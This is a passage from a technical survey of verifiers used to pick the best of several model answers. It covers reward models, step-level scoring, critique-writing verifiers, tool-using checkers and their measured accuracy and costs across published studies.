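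Other training data comes in pairs. A reader may be unable to call an essay right or wrong but still be able to say which of two essays is better. The standard pairwise loss uses the difference between the two raw scores, with y⁺ now the preferred answer:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(z(x, y^+) - z(x, y^-)\right)\right]$$

A reward model can be trained on pairs of answers with a loss that depends only on the difference between their raw scores. Scores of 3 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other give a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of 103 and 101. A model trained this way can rank candidates for best-of-N, but no fixed score means that an answer is right, so the scores alone can't show that all the candidates are wrong.

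With either loss, the model scores a candidate in one forward pass, processing the problem and the solution once without generating any text. It normally scores each candidate separately. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that scores all the candidates together, so that agreement among them can raise or lower each score. With 64 candidates, it improved accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong baselines.

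### Scoring each step

The models described so far score the whole answer. A process reward model instead scores each step, and a rule combines the step scores into one number. Training applies the classification loss to every step up to the first wrong one. Later steps usually get no separate label, because everything after a mistake is assumed to be wrong too.

Suppose a process reward model scores two solutions to Mrs. Lim's problem. The solution that ends in 504 starts by taking 18 gallons as this morning's milk, and its later steps follow correctly from that mistake. With invented step scores, the common rules give:

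| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 616 (right) | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 504 (wrong) | 0.20, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Only the last-step rule picks the wrong solution. That rule makes more sense for a model whose score at each step estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, because the last score then reflects all the earlier steps. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, use the last score for Skywork's process reward model for that reason. They use the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to find the first wrong step. The choice of rule may matter little in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared all four rules and found only marginal differences,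 with the minimum slightly ahead.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. In the simplest generative verifier, the system shows the model a problem and a solution, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. Zhang and colleagues found that this method did about as well as a learned reward model, or slightly better.

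Their main method has the model write a critique v before answering. Critiques vary from one attempt to the next, so the system collects K of them and averages the probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p\left(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i\right)$$

If four critiques of the 504 solution give 0.02, 0.05, 0.97 and 0.04, their average is 0.27, so the score stays low even though one critique missed the mistake. Iyengar's analysis of repeated judging showed that averaging can't correct an error that most of the critiques make.

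Training such a verifier requires examples of good critiques. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write critiques for grade-school problems and kept those whose verdict matched the known label. That filter is weak on its own, because a guessed verdict has a 50% chance of being right. So they also gave Gemini a solution known to reach the right answer, which made errors easier to find. The verifier was not given these reference solutions in training or in use.

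In one of their examples, both methods judge the same flawed solution. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it, and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her working time spent editing. The solution correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, then calculates (90/7.5) × 100 and gives 12%. That expression mixes minutes with hours, and it actually equals 1,200. The correct answer is 1.5/7.5, or 20%.

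The learned reward model gave the solution 0.84, possibly because 12% looks like a reasonable answer. The generative verifier checked the steps, found at the third that the editing time should be in hours, and calculated 20%. Its average score across the critiques was 0.25, so some of them probably missed the mistake.

The gap between the two scores varies from case to case. The scores were 0.999 and 0.0015 for a solution that overlooked the word "each" in a question about streaming prices, and 0.83 and 0.44 for a solution with an algebra slip in a harder problem. A score of 0.44 is low enough to reject the second solution at a threshold of 0.5, but that solution could still rank above a correct one that the critiques misjudged. Zhang and colleagues chose all three cases to illustrate their method, so the cases show how a critique can help but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

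### The 2024 comparison and later tests

The wider results from 2024 also favoured critiques. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of verifier on grade-school problems only, then used them to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark:

| MMLU subject | One try | Learned reward model | Generative verifier with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
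| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Critiques gave better results in every row, with a wider margin on the harder subjects, but the reward model alone achieved most of the gain. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the reward model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. Training also mattered, since the small trained verifiers outperformed the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, which judged answers without verifier training.

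The comparison did not give the two methods equal computation. With 32 critiques for each of 32 candidates, the generative verifier writes 1,024 critiques per problem, while the reward model makes 32 passes. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a system could use that computation to generate more candidates instead.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside mathematics. They trained four verifiers from the same base models: a learned reward model and a generative verifier, each in a whole-answer and a step-by-step version. Besides mathematics problems, they used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The last column gives the correlation, across subjects, between a verifier's gain over majority vote and the average number of steps in a solution.

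| Verifier | Selection in mathematics | Selection across 14 subjects | Gain and solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, whole answer | weakest | about equal to step scoring | 0.32 |
| Reward model, each step | better than whole-answer scoring | about equal to whole-answer scoring | −0.06 |
| Generative, whole answer | best by a small margin | best overall | 0.40 |
| Generative, each step | close second | weakest | −0.61 |

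The 2024 finding therefore held for critiques of whole answers, but step-by-step critiques fell from second place to last. Whole-answer critiques also beat both reward models on GPQA, and the generative verifiers did much better than the reward models on separate medical and legal questions.

Length explains part of the reversal. Suppose a verifier independently flags each correct step as wrong 2% of the time and rejects any solution with a flagged step. It would then reject 18% of correct solutions with 10 steps and 45% of those with 30. Longer solutions also give the generator more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the errors, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Both step-by-step verifiers did especially badly on those solutions.

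Lee and colleagues found that whole-answer verifiers were using the reasoning in a solution rather than just recognising the final answer. When the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions, the verifiers became much less accurate.

The training data may also have hurt the step-by-step critiques. Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. Few critiques of long solutions passed this filter, so the verifier learned mostly from shorter solutions than it later had to judge. They tried better labels and a looser filter, but neither change made the training solutions much more like the test solutions or improved selection. It is therefore unclear how much the filter contributed to the poor result.

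*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train verifiers that pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Writing out long reasoning before judging added little for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters but was essential for one with 14 billion. The reasoning mattered most when the wrong programs were nearly right. It seems to help only if the verifier can reason well enough to use the extra text.

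### A score for anything

Learned verifiers can score almost any text, including many outputs that programs can't check, such as an essay or a reply to a patient's question. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of things a good reply should do, and a model judges whether the reply does each of them. *Aletheia*'s verifiers can also judge a program when nobody has written tests or set up the software needed to run it.

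Learned verifiers can also judge unfinished solutions. Kim and colleagues have a generator write several solutions at once. Whenever one of them reaches the word "Wait", the system prompts the generator for an answer based on the reasoning so far, and the verifier scores it. Generation stops as soon as any answer scores above a threshold. This method matched the best accuracy of the baseline verifiers in less than half the time. A generative verifier would be too slow for such frequent checks, because it takes about 130 seconds to choose among 16 candidates, while their verifier takes 0.006 seconds. But their verifier uses the generator's internal states, so it can't judge text from a model that provides only its output.

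Coverage, as defined so far, includes wrong scores, so a learned verifier can have coverage close to 100% without being useful. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) had five existing process reward models each choose among N candidate solutions to MATH-500 problems. Averaged over three generators and three values of N, two of the five scored 49.6% and 46.1%, below the 50.2% for majority vote. With the strongest generator and 64 candidates, majority vote scored 70.6%, higher than all five models.

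Rubrics have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-accept rate and the true-reject rate, ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. A rubric can also omit something important, and a judge that scored every item correctly would still miss it.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

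Many model judges accept too many wrong answers, but some learned verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models, including AceMath-7B-RM, the strict one mentioned earlier. They took problems with known solutions, introduced errors into half of the solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the models' mistakes. The rubric figures in the table come from *Checking the Checkers* and measure a weak judge against a panel of stronger models.

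| Verifier | Material | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K solutions | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | programs from APPS, a coding benchmark | 53% | 23.3% |
| Weak judge | medical rubric items | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge | science rubric items | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The two mathematics models do the same task on the same data, but one accepts about ten times as many wrong answers as the other. If the generator is right 30% of the time, RM-Mistral-7B's rates imply that at most 38% of the answers it accepts are correct.

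With a lower threshold, AceMath-7B-RM would reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones. Its low scores for right answers may also do little harm in best-of-N selection, because a right answer is still chosen if every wrong answer scores lower.

Zhou and colleagues found a much higher rate of false rejects on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports a rate of 0.6% for the easiest quarter of their problems and 49.0% for the hardest quarter. In 39.1% of the false rejects on hard problems, the verifier also made a mistake in its own attempt at the answer.

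### Consistency and correctness

Some reward models seem to judge whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that deleting the problem statement hardly changed the scores, while altering numbers in the solution or disrupting the order of its reasoning changed them considerably.

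Tiwari and colleagues found that process reward models differ in how much their scores depend on the question. When solutions were paired with unrelated questions, Skywork's process reward model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly left its score unchanged. When false assumptions were inserted into the reasoning, the Qwen model cut some scores from near 1 to near 0 but left many others almost as high as before, and the Skywork model's scores generally changed less.

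Rewording a solution or changing its length nearly always moved both models' scores by less than 0.1, so the models don't simply reward length. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that they detect fluent reasoning without verifying its logic. The results would also make sense if the models check whether each step follows from the ones before it but give too little weight to the question.

In best-of-N, all candidates answer the same question, so a completely unrelated solution is unlikely, but misreading the question is common. The 504 solution is based on a misreading of 18 gallons as this morning's milk, but the rest of it is consistent with that misreading, so a verifier that mainly checks consistency could score it as highly as the right answer.

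Some model judges even accept responses that have no content, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

### Stronger generators and shared errors

Strong generators also commonly make consistent mistakes. In the comparison described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of the strong model's wrong solutions. Even if it accepted all of that model's correct solutions, its balanced accuracy would be 58.5%.

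Improving the judge brings limited gains. On hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as the verifier's own mathematical ability increased. With strong generators, GPT-4o added little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain from filtering peaked at about 10 points. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studies questions about videos, found that model judges were worth using only when majority vote left room for improvement and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family. When reading the candidates added nothing, having the verifier answer the question itself was more efficient and more accurate.

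For panels, the nine-judge study mentioned earlier calculates the number of independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2, as reported earlier. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred judges with errors this similar would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

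*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests a panel of nine judges, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. The paper estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

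Part of the problem was that the judges shared a bias toward labeling items as contradictions. Only 16.5% of the items were contradictions, but wrongly choosing that label accounted for about half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them with other standard methods, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

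The correct label here was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the shared errors on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two replies.

### Labels made by programs

Most of the verifiers in this comparison learned from labels that a program produced. Kim and colleagues, for example, used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. Such a program can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and it misses some right answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based matchers recognise 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. If a reward model were trained on the science labels, about half of the right answers in its training data would be marked wrong.

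How much a verifier learns from errors in its training labels depends on their pattern. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with step labels from people, the process reward model became much less accurate, while the step-by-step generative verifier lost less accuracy. A matcher's errors, however, are systematic. If it always rejects answers given in hours when the key is in minutes, every such example trains the verifier to make the same mistake, and more data won't correct it. Labels from people also contain errors, and *Checking the Checkers* estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

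Automatic step labels depend less directly on the answer key. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model finish a solution 32 to 128 times from each step and recorded the share of attempts that reached the right answer. Under a common rule, a step counts as right if any attempt succeeds. But many wrong steps pass that test, because the model can notice the mistake and recover. For example, a solution that wrongly takes 18 gallons as this morning's milk may still reach the right answer, 616.

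Zhao and colleagues compared the share of attempts that succeeded before and after each step of a solution. They accepted a step only if the share after it was at least 0.8 times the share before it, so a step that lowered the share from a half to a quarter, a ratio of 0.5, would be rejected. They also had a language model judge the steps and discarded every solution on which the two sets of labels disagreed, which removed about 51% of the data. The remaining labels can still be wrong, because the judge can make the same mistake as the automatic procedure.

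Code verifiers also inherit the weaknesses of the test suites used to label their training data. Venkatkrishna and colleagues labelled programs by running them on about 25 machine-generated tests per problem. They kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of known correct programs and rejected more than 90% of known incorrect ones. A suite that barely meets this standard still accepts nearly one in ten incorrect programs. If an incorrect program is the only one in its list to pass every test, training rewards the verifier for choosing it.

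## What does a model verifier gain by running tools?

A generative verifier can follow a solution correctly and still get a multiplication wrong, and it has no access to facts that were missing from its training data. Tools are meant to fix both problems. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) classifies the tools used by 34 model judges and finds that code execution and search are the most common.

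A tool-using verifier works in a loop. It picks a claim, writes code or a search query to test it, reads the result, and then either tests something else or gives a verdict. Each of the model's decisions can go wrong, as these examples from Mrs. Lim's problem show, where the 504 solution misreads the 18 gallons:

| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a claim | the verifier tests a true claim and skips the false one | it runs 144 × 3.5, gets 504 and accepts the solution |
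| Writing the code | the code repeats the candidate's mistake | it runs (68 + 82 + 18 − 24) × 3.5 and gets 504 again |
| Reading the result | the verifier misinterprets a correct output | it gets 616.0 for a right solution and rejects "616" as different |

Running code reveals the misreading only if the verifier has already worked out the right amount of milk, so tools should help more with faulty calculations than with misread questions.

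### An early version

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model called Themis, built from the open chat model Vicuna-7B. Themis first writes a thought about whether a tool would help. It then calls one of seven tools, such as a calculator, a translator or Google Search, and writes a rationale after receiving the output. A final layer turns all of this into a score. The training data consisted of 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls, the rationales and many of the bad answers.

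On test questions of the same kinds, Themis ranked the good answer higher 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a reward model without tools. The largest gain was in translation, from 34% to 91%. Accuracy on calculator questions rose only from 94.2% to 98.1%, and on questions that used Google Search it fell from 72.4% to 64.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the search questions' mixed sources, including Reddit.

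When the tools' outputs were changed so that a right answer became wrong, for example from "Sunny" to "Raining", Themis's accuracy hardly fell. This shows that it was following the tool, so a faulty tool would mislead it just as easily. Without training on written rationales, its accuracy on questions that needed several tools dropped from 99.3% to 68.7%.

### Filtering before scoring

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked whether tools could let very small models check their own answers. They first had Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers, where the wrong totals were within 5% of the right ones. The smaller model got much worse as the sums grew longer, while the larger one did not. When the smaller model wrote a program to do each sum, most of this decline disappeared.

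T1 therefore checks each candidate y in two stages. The tool stage gives f(y), which is 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails, and a reward model or generative verifier gives a score r(y). In its simplest form, the system submits the candidate with the highest product:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y)\, r(y)$$

For mathematics, the small model writes four short Python programs to test each solution, and the solution passes if at least one of them prints "True". This keeps a single faulty program from eliminating a correct solution, but gives a wrong solution four chances to pass. In the experiments, the system adds up the scores of the passing solutions that share each final answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

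The first of Kang and colleagues' two theoretical arguments concerns a model that must say whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ possible questions, or 2 billion for M = 1,000. Using an earlier theorem about memorization, they argue that a model that makes almost no mistakes must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as M³, while a model with a perfect adding tool needs to store none. This treats every sum as a separate fact, but a model could instead learn column addition, which is a short procedure. The argument also assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly. Kang and colleagues call the analysis a conceptual illustration.

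The second argument is that a lower false-accept rate always improves selection from two or more candidates if the true-accept rate stays the same, which also follows from the earlier success formula with a fallback. But a real filter changes both rates, because some of its programs reject correct solutions. The precision and recall that Kang and colleagues report for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on MATH-500 imply that the filter cut the false-accept rate from about 18% to 8% and raised the false-reject rate from 22% to 26%. The net effect was good, since the ratio t/f roughly doubled and the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 62% to 77%.

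The same Llama model generated the 64 candidates for each problem and, after separate training for each role, verified them:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Majority vote | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| Generative verifier | 45.4% | 71.9% |
| Generative verifier, two stages without tools | 46.0% | not given |
| Tool filter, then generative verifier | 50.6% | 74.6% |
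| Process reward model | 47.4% | not given |
| Tool filter alone | 52.4% | 73.6% |
| Tool filter, then process reward model | 53.2% | not given |

In the fourth row, which serves as a control, a second stage of verification without tools added only 0.6 points on MATH-500. The tool filter added 5.2, so the gain did not come just from checking twice. The tool filter alone did better than the filter followed by the generative verifier, which suggests that the small model's critiques made the final choice worse on these problems.

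With the process reward model, the filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but it made results worse in geometry and on the hardest level of MATH-500. The filter still helped when a larger model wrote the critiques, but by a smaller margin.

Kang and colleagues give one example in which the filter succeeds and one in which it fails. In the first, half the value of 3x − 9 is x + 37, and the task is to find x. The solution incorrectly doubles 37 to get 374, which leads to x = 383. The generative verifier approved every step. The program solved the original equation again without checking the faulty multiplication, got 83, and rejected the solution.

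In the second, the solution correctly gives 3√3/4. The program calculated the square root of 27/16, which is the same number, but Python had already turned 27/16 into the decimal 1.6875. The result was also a decimal, so an exact comparison with 3√3/4 returned "False". The generative verifier had accepted this solution, but T1 cannot restore a candidate once the filter has removed it.

### Tools or more reasoning?

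A model that uses a tool often does more reasoning as well, since it has to plan the check and interpret the result. Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, help separate the effect of the tool from that of the extra reasoning.

The first is from Zhao and colleagues, whose verifier GenPRM judges each step of a solution. It writes an analysis of the step and then a program to check it. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, which GenPRM uses to give its verdict. When the output contradicted the analysis in a training example, the model writing the example usually reconsidered until the two agreed. The table gives average F1 scores for finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions.

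| Training examples contain | When judging, the verifier uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| verdicts only | no analysis or code | 60.0 |
| code | code, without running it | 64.2 |
| code | code and its output | 69.6 |
| analysis | analysis | 78.8 |
| analysis and code | analysis | 79.3 |
| analysis and code | analysis and code, without running it | 79.9 |
| analysis and code | analysis, code and its output | 80.5 |

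Written analysis raised the score by 18.8 points over a verdict alone. Adding code and its output to the analysis raised it by only another 1.2 points, and half of that gain came from writing the code without running it. Execution helped more without analysis, adding 5.4 points. On the OlympiadBench problems, the verifier trained only on analysis scored 80.5, higher than the full system's 78.4.

The second ablation concerns selection. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, started from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and gave it a fixed procedure with three stages:

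1. Plan: list the steps of the solution that need checking, without checking them yet.
2. Validate: work through the list, with up to three calls to Python.
3. Verdict: review the findings and answer "True" or "False".

The verifier does this twice for each solution. The forward pass checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. The backward pass starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets the problem's conditions. In principle, the backward pass should help with misreadings like the one behind 504. The score is the average of the probabilities of "True" from the two passes.

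To train the verifier, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples of the procedure that had ended in a correct verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Every verifier in the comparison chose from the same candidates, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote. Gaokao2023 is a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

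| Verifier | MATH-500, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | Gaokao2023, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 52.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Structured checking, no tools | 73.2% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Structured checking with Python | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Averaged over the six columns, structured checking without tools gained 2.8 points over the base model, and adding Python gained another 1.3. The contribution of each varied a lot. With 32 candidates on Gaokao2023, structured checking alone did not help, and the whole gain came with Python. With 64 candidates on MATH-500, Python added 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500.

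These figures isolate the effect of Python better than they distinguish the effect of the system's structure from that of extra computation. The full verifier writes 3.3 times as much text per solution as the base model, but the ablation does not test the obvious alternative of having the base model judge each solution three times and averaging the scores. Some of the 2.8 points may also come from training. Zhang and colleagues report the same 79.0% for their trained verifier and in a comparison of model sizes that they describe as training-free, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

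Running Python accounts for 1.6 points of AgentV-RL's headline 25.2-point lead over a strong reward model that scores whole answers. On MATH-500 with 128 candidates, AgentV-RL reached 79.0% and the reward model, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, reached 53.8%. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% before any of the additions, so 18.6 points of the lead come from using a reasoning model instead of that reward model. Structured checking accounts for another 5.0. AgentV-RL led the best process reward model by 8.8 points, but that model did better on GSM8K, with 95.4% to AgentV-RL's 93.3%. The main comparison leaves out majority vote.

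The verifier did not use Python often. It made an average of 1.60 calls when its verdict was correct and 1.34 when it was wrong, and at least half of the wrong verdicts involved no calls. About 88% of the calls ran successfully in both groups, so crashes don't explain the wrong verdicts. More calls might have prevented some of them, but it is also possible that the problems it misjudged required little calculation.

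### Checking facts by search

Factual text calls for a search engine instead of a calculator. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so the usual method breaks the text up before checking it. SAFE, a system from 2024 that many later ones build on, works roughly like this:

1. Split the text into individual claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It has eight storeys" becomes "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys".
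3. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
4. Have a language model decide whether the results support the claim, then combine the verdicts.

Each step can introduce an error. A bad rewrite may attach the eight storeys to the wrong tower, and a search result may be too short to settle the question. The system also needs a rule for claims it finds nothing about. T1's fact-checker, which reads three Wikipedia abstracts per answer, treats such claims as correct. This avoids rejecting true but obscure claims, but it also accepts invented details that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

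T1 generally improved selection on questions about health, economics and history, though less consistently than in mathematics. It did much better when Kang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia abstracts with documents that GPT-4o had written for each question. Poor retrieval probably limited its performance, although documents written for a question may come close to revealing the answer.

Later systems change particular steps of the method. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is already confident, and reads longer passages from the documents it finds. *DeepFact* (2026) checks research reports, where a claim may depend on something many pages earlier. Its checker reads the whole report for context, plans several different searches, summarises what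 it finds, and continues until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to do the whole job, including grouping related claims so that evidence for one can be used to check another.

Access to search alone does not make a verifier reliable. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested DeepVerifier, which breaks the check into smaller questions, on the answers of a web research agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without this step, the verifier could still consult outside sources, but it tended to solve the whole task again and could make the same reasoning errors as the agent. This version was right 87% of the time when it flagged an answer as wrong, but it accepted many wrong answers. The full system's F1 score was 12 to 48% higher than those of the reduced versions.

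Breaking up the question also helps when choosing among several answers. A search question may ask for a person who meets five conditions, and a candidate who meets only four can look convincing. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each question into smaller ones that can be checked separately, scores every candidate on all of them, and submits the candidate with the highest total. With four candidates, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by an average of 8.2 points across four search benchmarks. The result is good evidence for splitting the question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of running new searches during the check.

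AgentV-RL was also tested with web search instead of Python, on answers to 150 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. It correctly judged 66% of the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-4B and 63% for Mistral-Small-24B, a larger model without tools. The test did not include AgentV-RL without search, so the tool's contribution to the gain over Qwen3-4B again can't be separated from the contributions of the structure and the training.

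### One judge with three tools

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave the same judge tools for facts, code and mathematics. The judge has to pick the better of two responses to a request. A language model first decides which tools suit the responses. The fact tool follows a version of SAFE's steps, the code tool runs the program and can write tests for it, and the mathematics tool checks calculations in Python. The model then reads the tools' conclusions and chooses a response. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

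The ordinary judge was GPT-4o with either a simple prompt, which just asks for the better response, or a detailed one, which also asks it to write its own answer for comparison. These are the shares of pairs on which the judge chose correctly:

| Pairs | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts | detailed | 78% | 80% |
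| RewardMATH, mathematics solutions | simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH, mathematics solutions | detailed | 88% | 93% |
| APPS, hard programming problems | detailed | 38% | 72% |

For the factual texts, the researchers took pairs of responses by GPT-4o-mini and put one to three factual errors into one response in each pair. Human annotators chose the correct response in 77% of the pairs they did not call a tie. Tools added 18 points to the simple prompt but only 2 to the detailed one. Without tools, switching from the simple prompt to the detailed one added 15 points.

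The comparison on APPS exaggerates the gain from running tools, which is the most impressive of the results. The correct programs were existing solutions from the dataset, while GPT-4 had written all the wrong ones. Judges without tools preferred GPT-4's programs, perhaps because of their style, and so did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Running the code corrected that preference. Measured against guessing, the gain is 22 points instead of 34.

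On other tasks, the tools didn't help or made the results worse. One test used 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, pairing the right solution to each with GPT-4o's wrong one. The system with tools chose correctly only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. If these problems are like the rest of GSM8K, the hard part is mostly setting up the calculation, and code can't help a judge that sets it up wrongly. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4o was already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise.

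The judge also made errors by choosing the wrong tool. The researchers read 30 cases from general chat and safety tasks in which the judge had used a tool and preferred the wrong response. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it checked the facts in two responses to a harmful request and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the one that refused. In 18 of the 30 cases, the judge was also wrong without tools.

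GPT-4o did not improve notably on any of the four datasets when given search and a code interpreter without the separate steps for choosing tools and weighing their results. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in a readable format. Themis scored 48.0 to 49.5% on the researchers' data, no better than guessing. The researchers could not rule out a fault in their own setup, and Themis's code tool needs test cases that their data did not include.

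## What does each kind of check cost?

Before any check can run, someone has to build the verifier by writing tests, setting up a machine to run them, or labelling data to train a model. Each check then uses computation and makes the user wait. Running many checks in parallel can shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

Training a verifier takes a lot of generated data, but the trained verifier can then check any number of similar tasks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) trained generative verifiers on critiques by GPT-4o. There were four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and GPT-4o wrote four critiques of each solution, for a total of 120,000 critiques before filtering. The training data for the learned reward model in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* came from ten models that each answered 32,000 problems,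 and a program graded the answers.

Each new task usually needs its own tests. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used an average of 244,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to produce tests for one software issue. For desktop tasks, people often write the checking scripts by hand, and the scripts need upkeep. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must name a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" but rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg", although both names refer to the same mountain.

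| Family | Building | Running one check | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | a known answer for each task | one comparison; no measured figure | no measured figure |
| Tests of small programs | tests for each task | Iyengar counts it as zero | no measured figure |
| Tests of whole projects | 244,300 tokens to write tests for one issue, plus a working copy of the project | no measured figure | no measured figure |
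| Constraint checker | rules, written by hand or learned from labelled outputs | a few lines of code; no measured figure | no measured figure |
| Proof checker | a formal statement for each problem | mostly the prover's work: 16,400 tokens per problem in Lin and colleagues' joint method | ten hours on 100 processor cores for Yao and colleagues' experiment |
| Learned reward model | 320,000 graded solutions | 1.3 × 10¹³ operations | 0.05 seconds |
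| Generative verifier | 120,000 critiques | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per critique | 9 minutes for two critiques |
| Tool-using verifier on a desktop | instructions for an existing model | 17 steps, 12 screenshots and 1,200 tokens of output | no measured figure |

The operations are basic arithmetic steps. The running and waiting figures for the learned reward model and the generative verifier come from one experiment on competition mathematics that used a single GPU.

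### One score or several critiques

Solutions and critiques can each run to thousands of tokens, so counting these long generations is a convenient way to measure compute. Sampling N candidates and scoring them with a learned reward model takes N long generations and N quick scoring passes. With a generative verifier that writes M critiques of each candidate, the total is N(1 + M) long generations. For N = 16 and M = 8, that is 16 solutions plus 128 critiques, or 144 generations. The same compute could produce 144 solutions for a majority vote.

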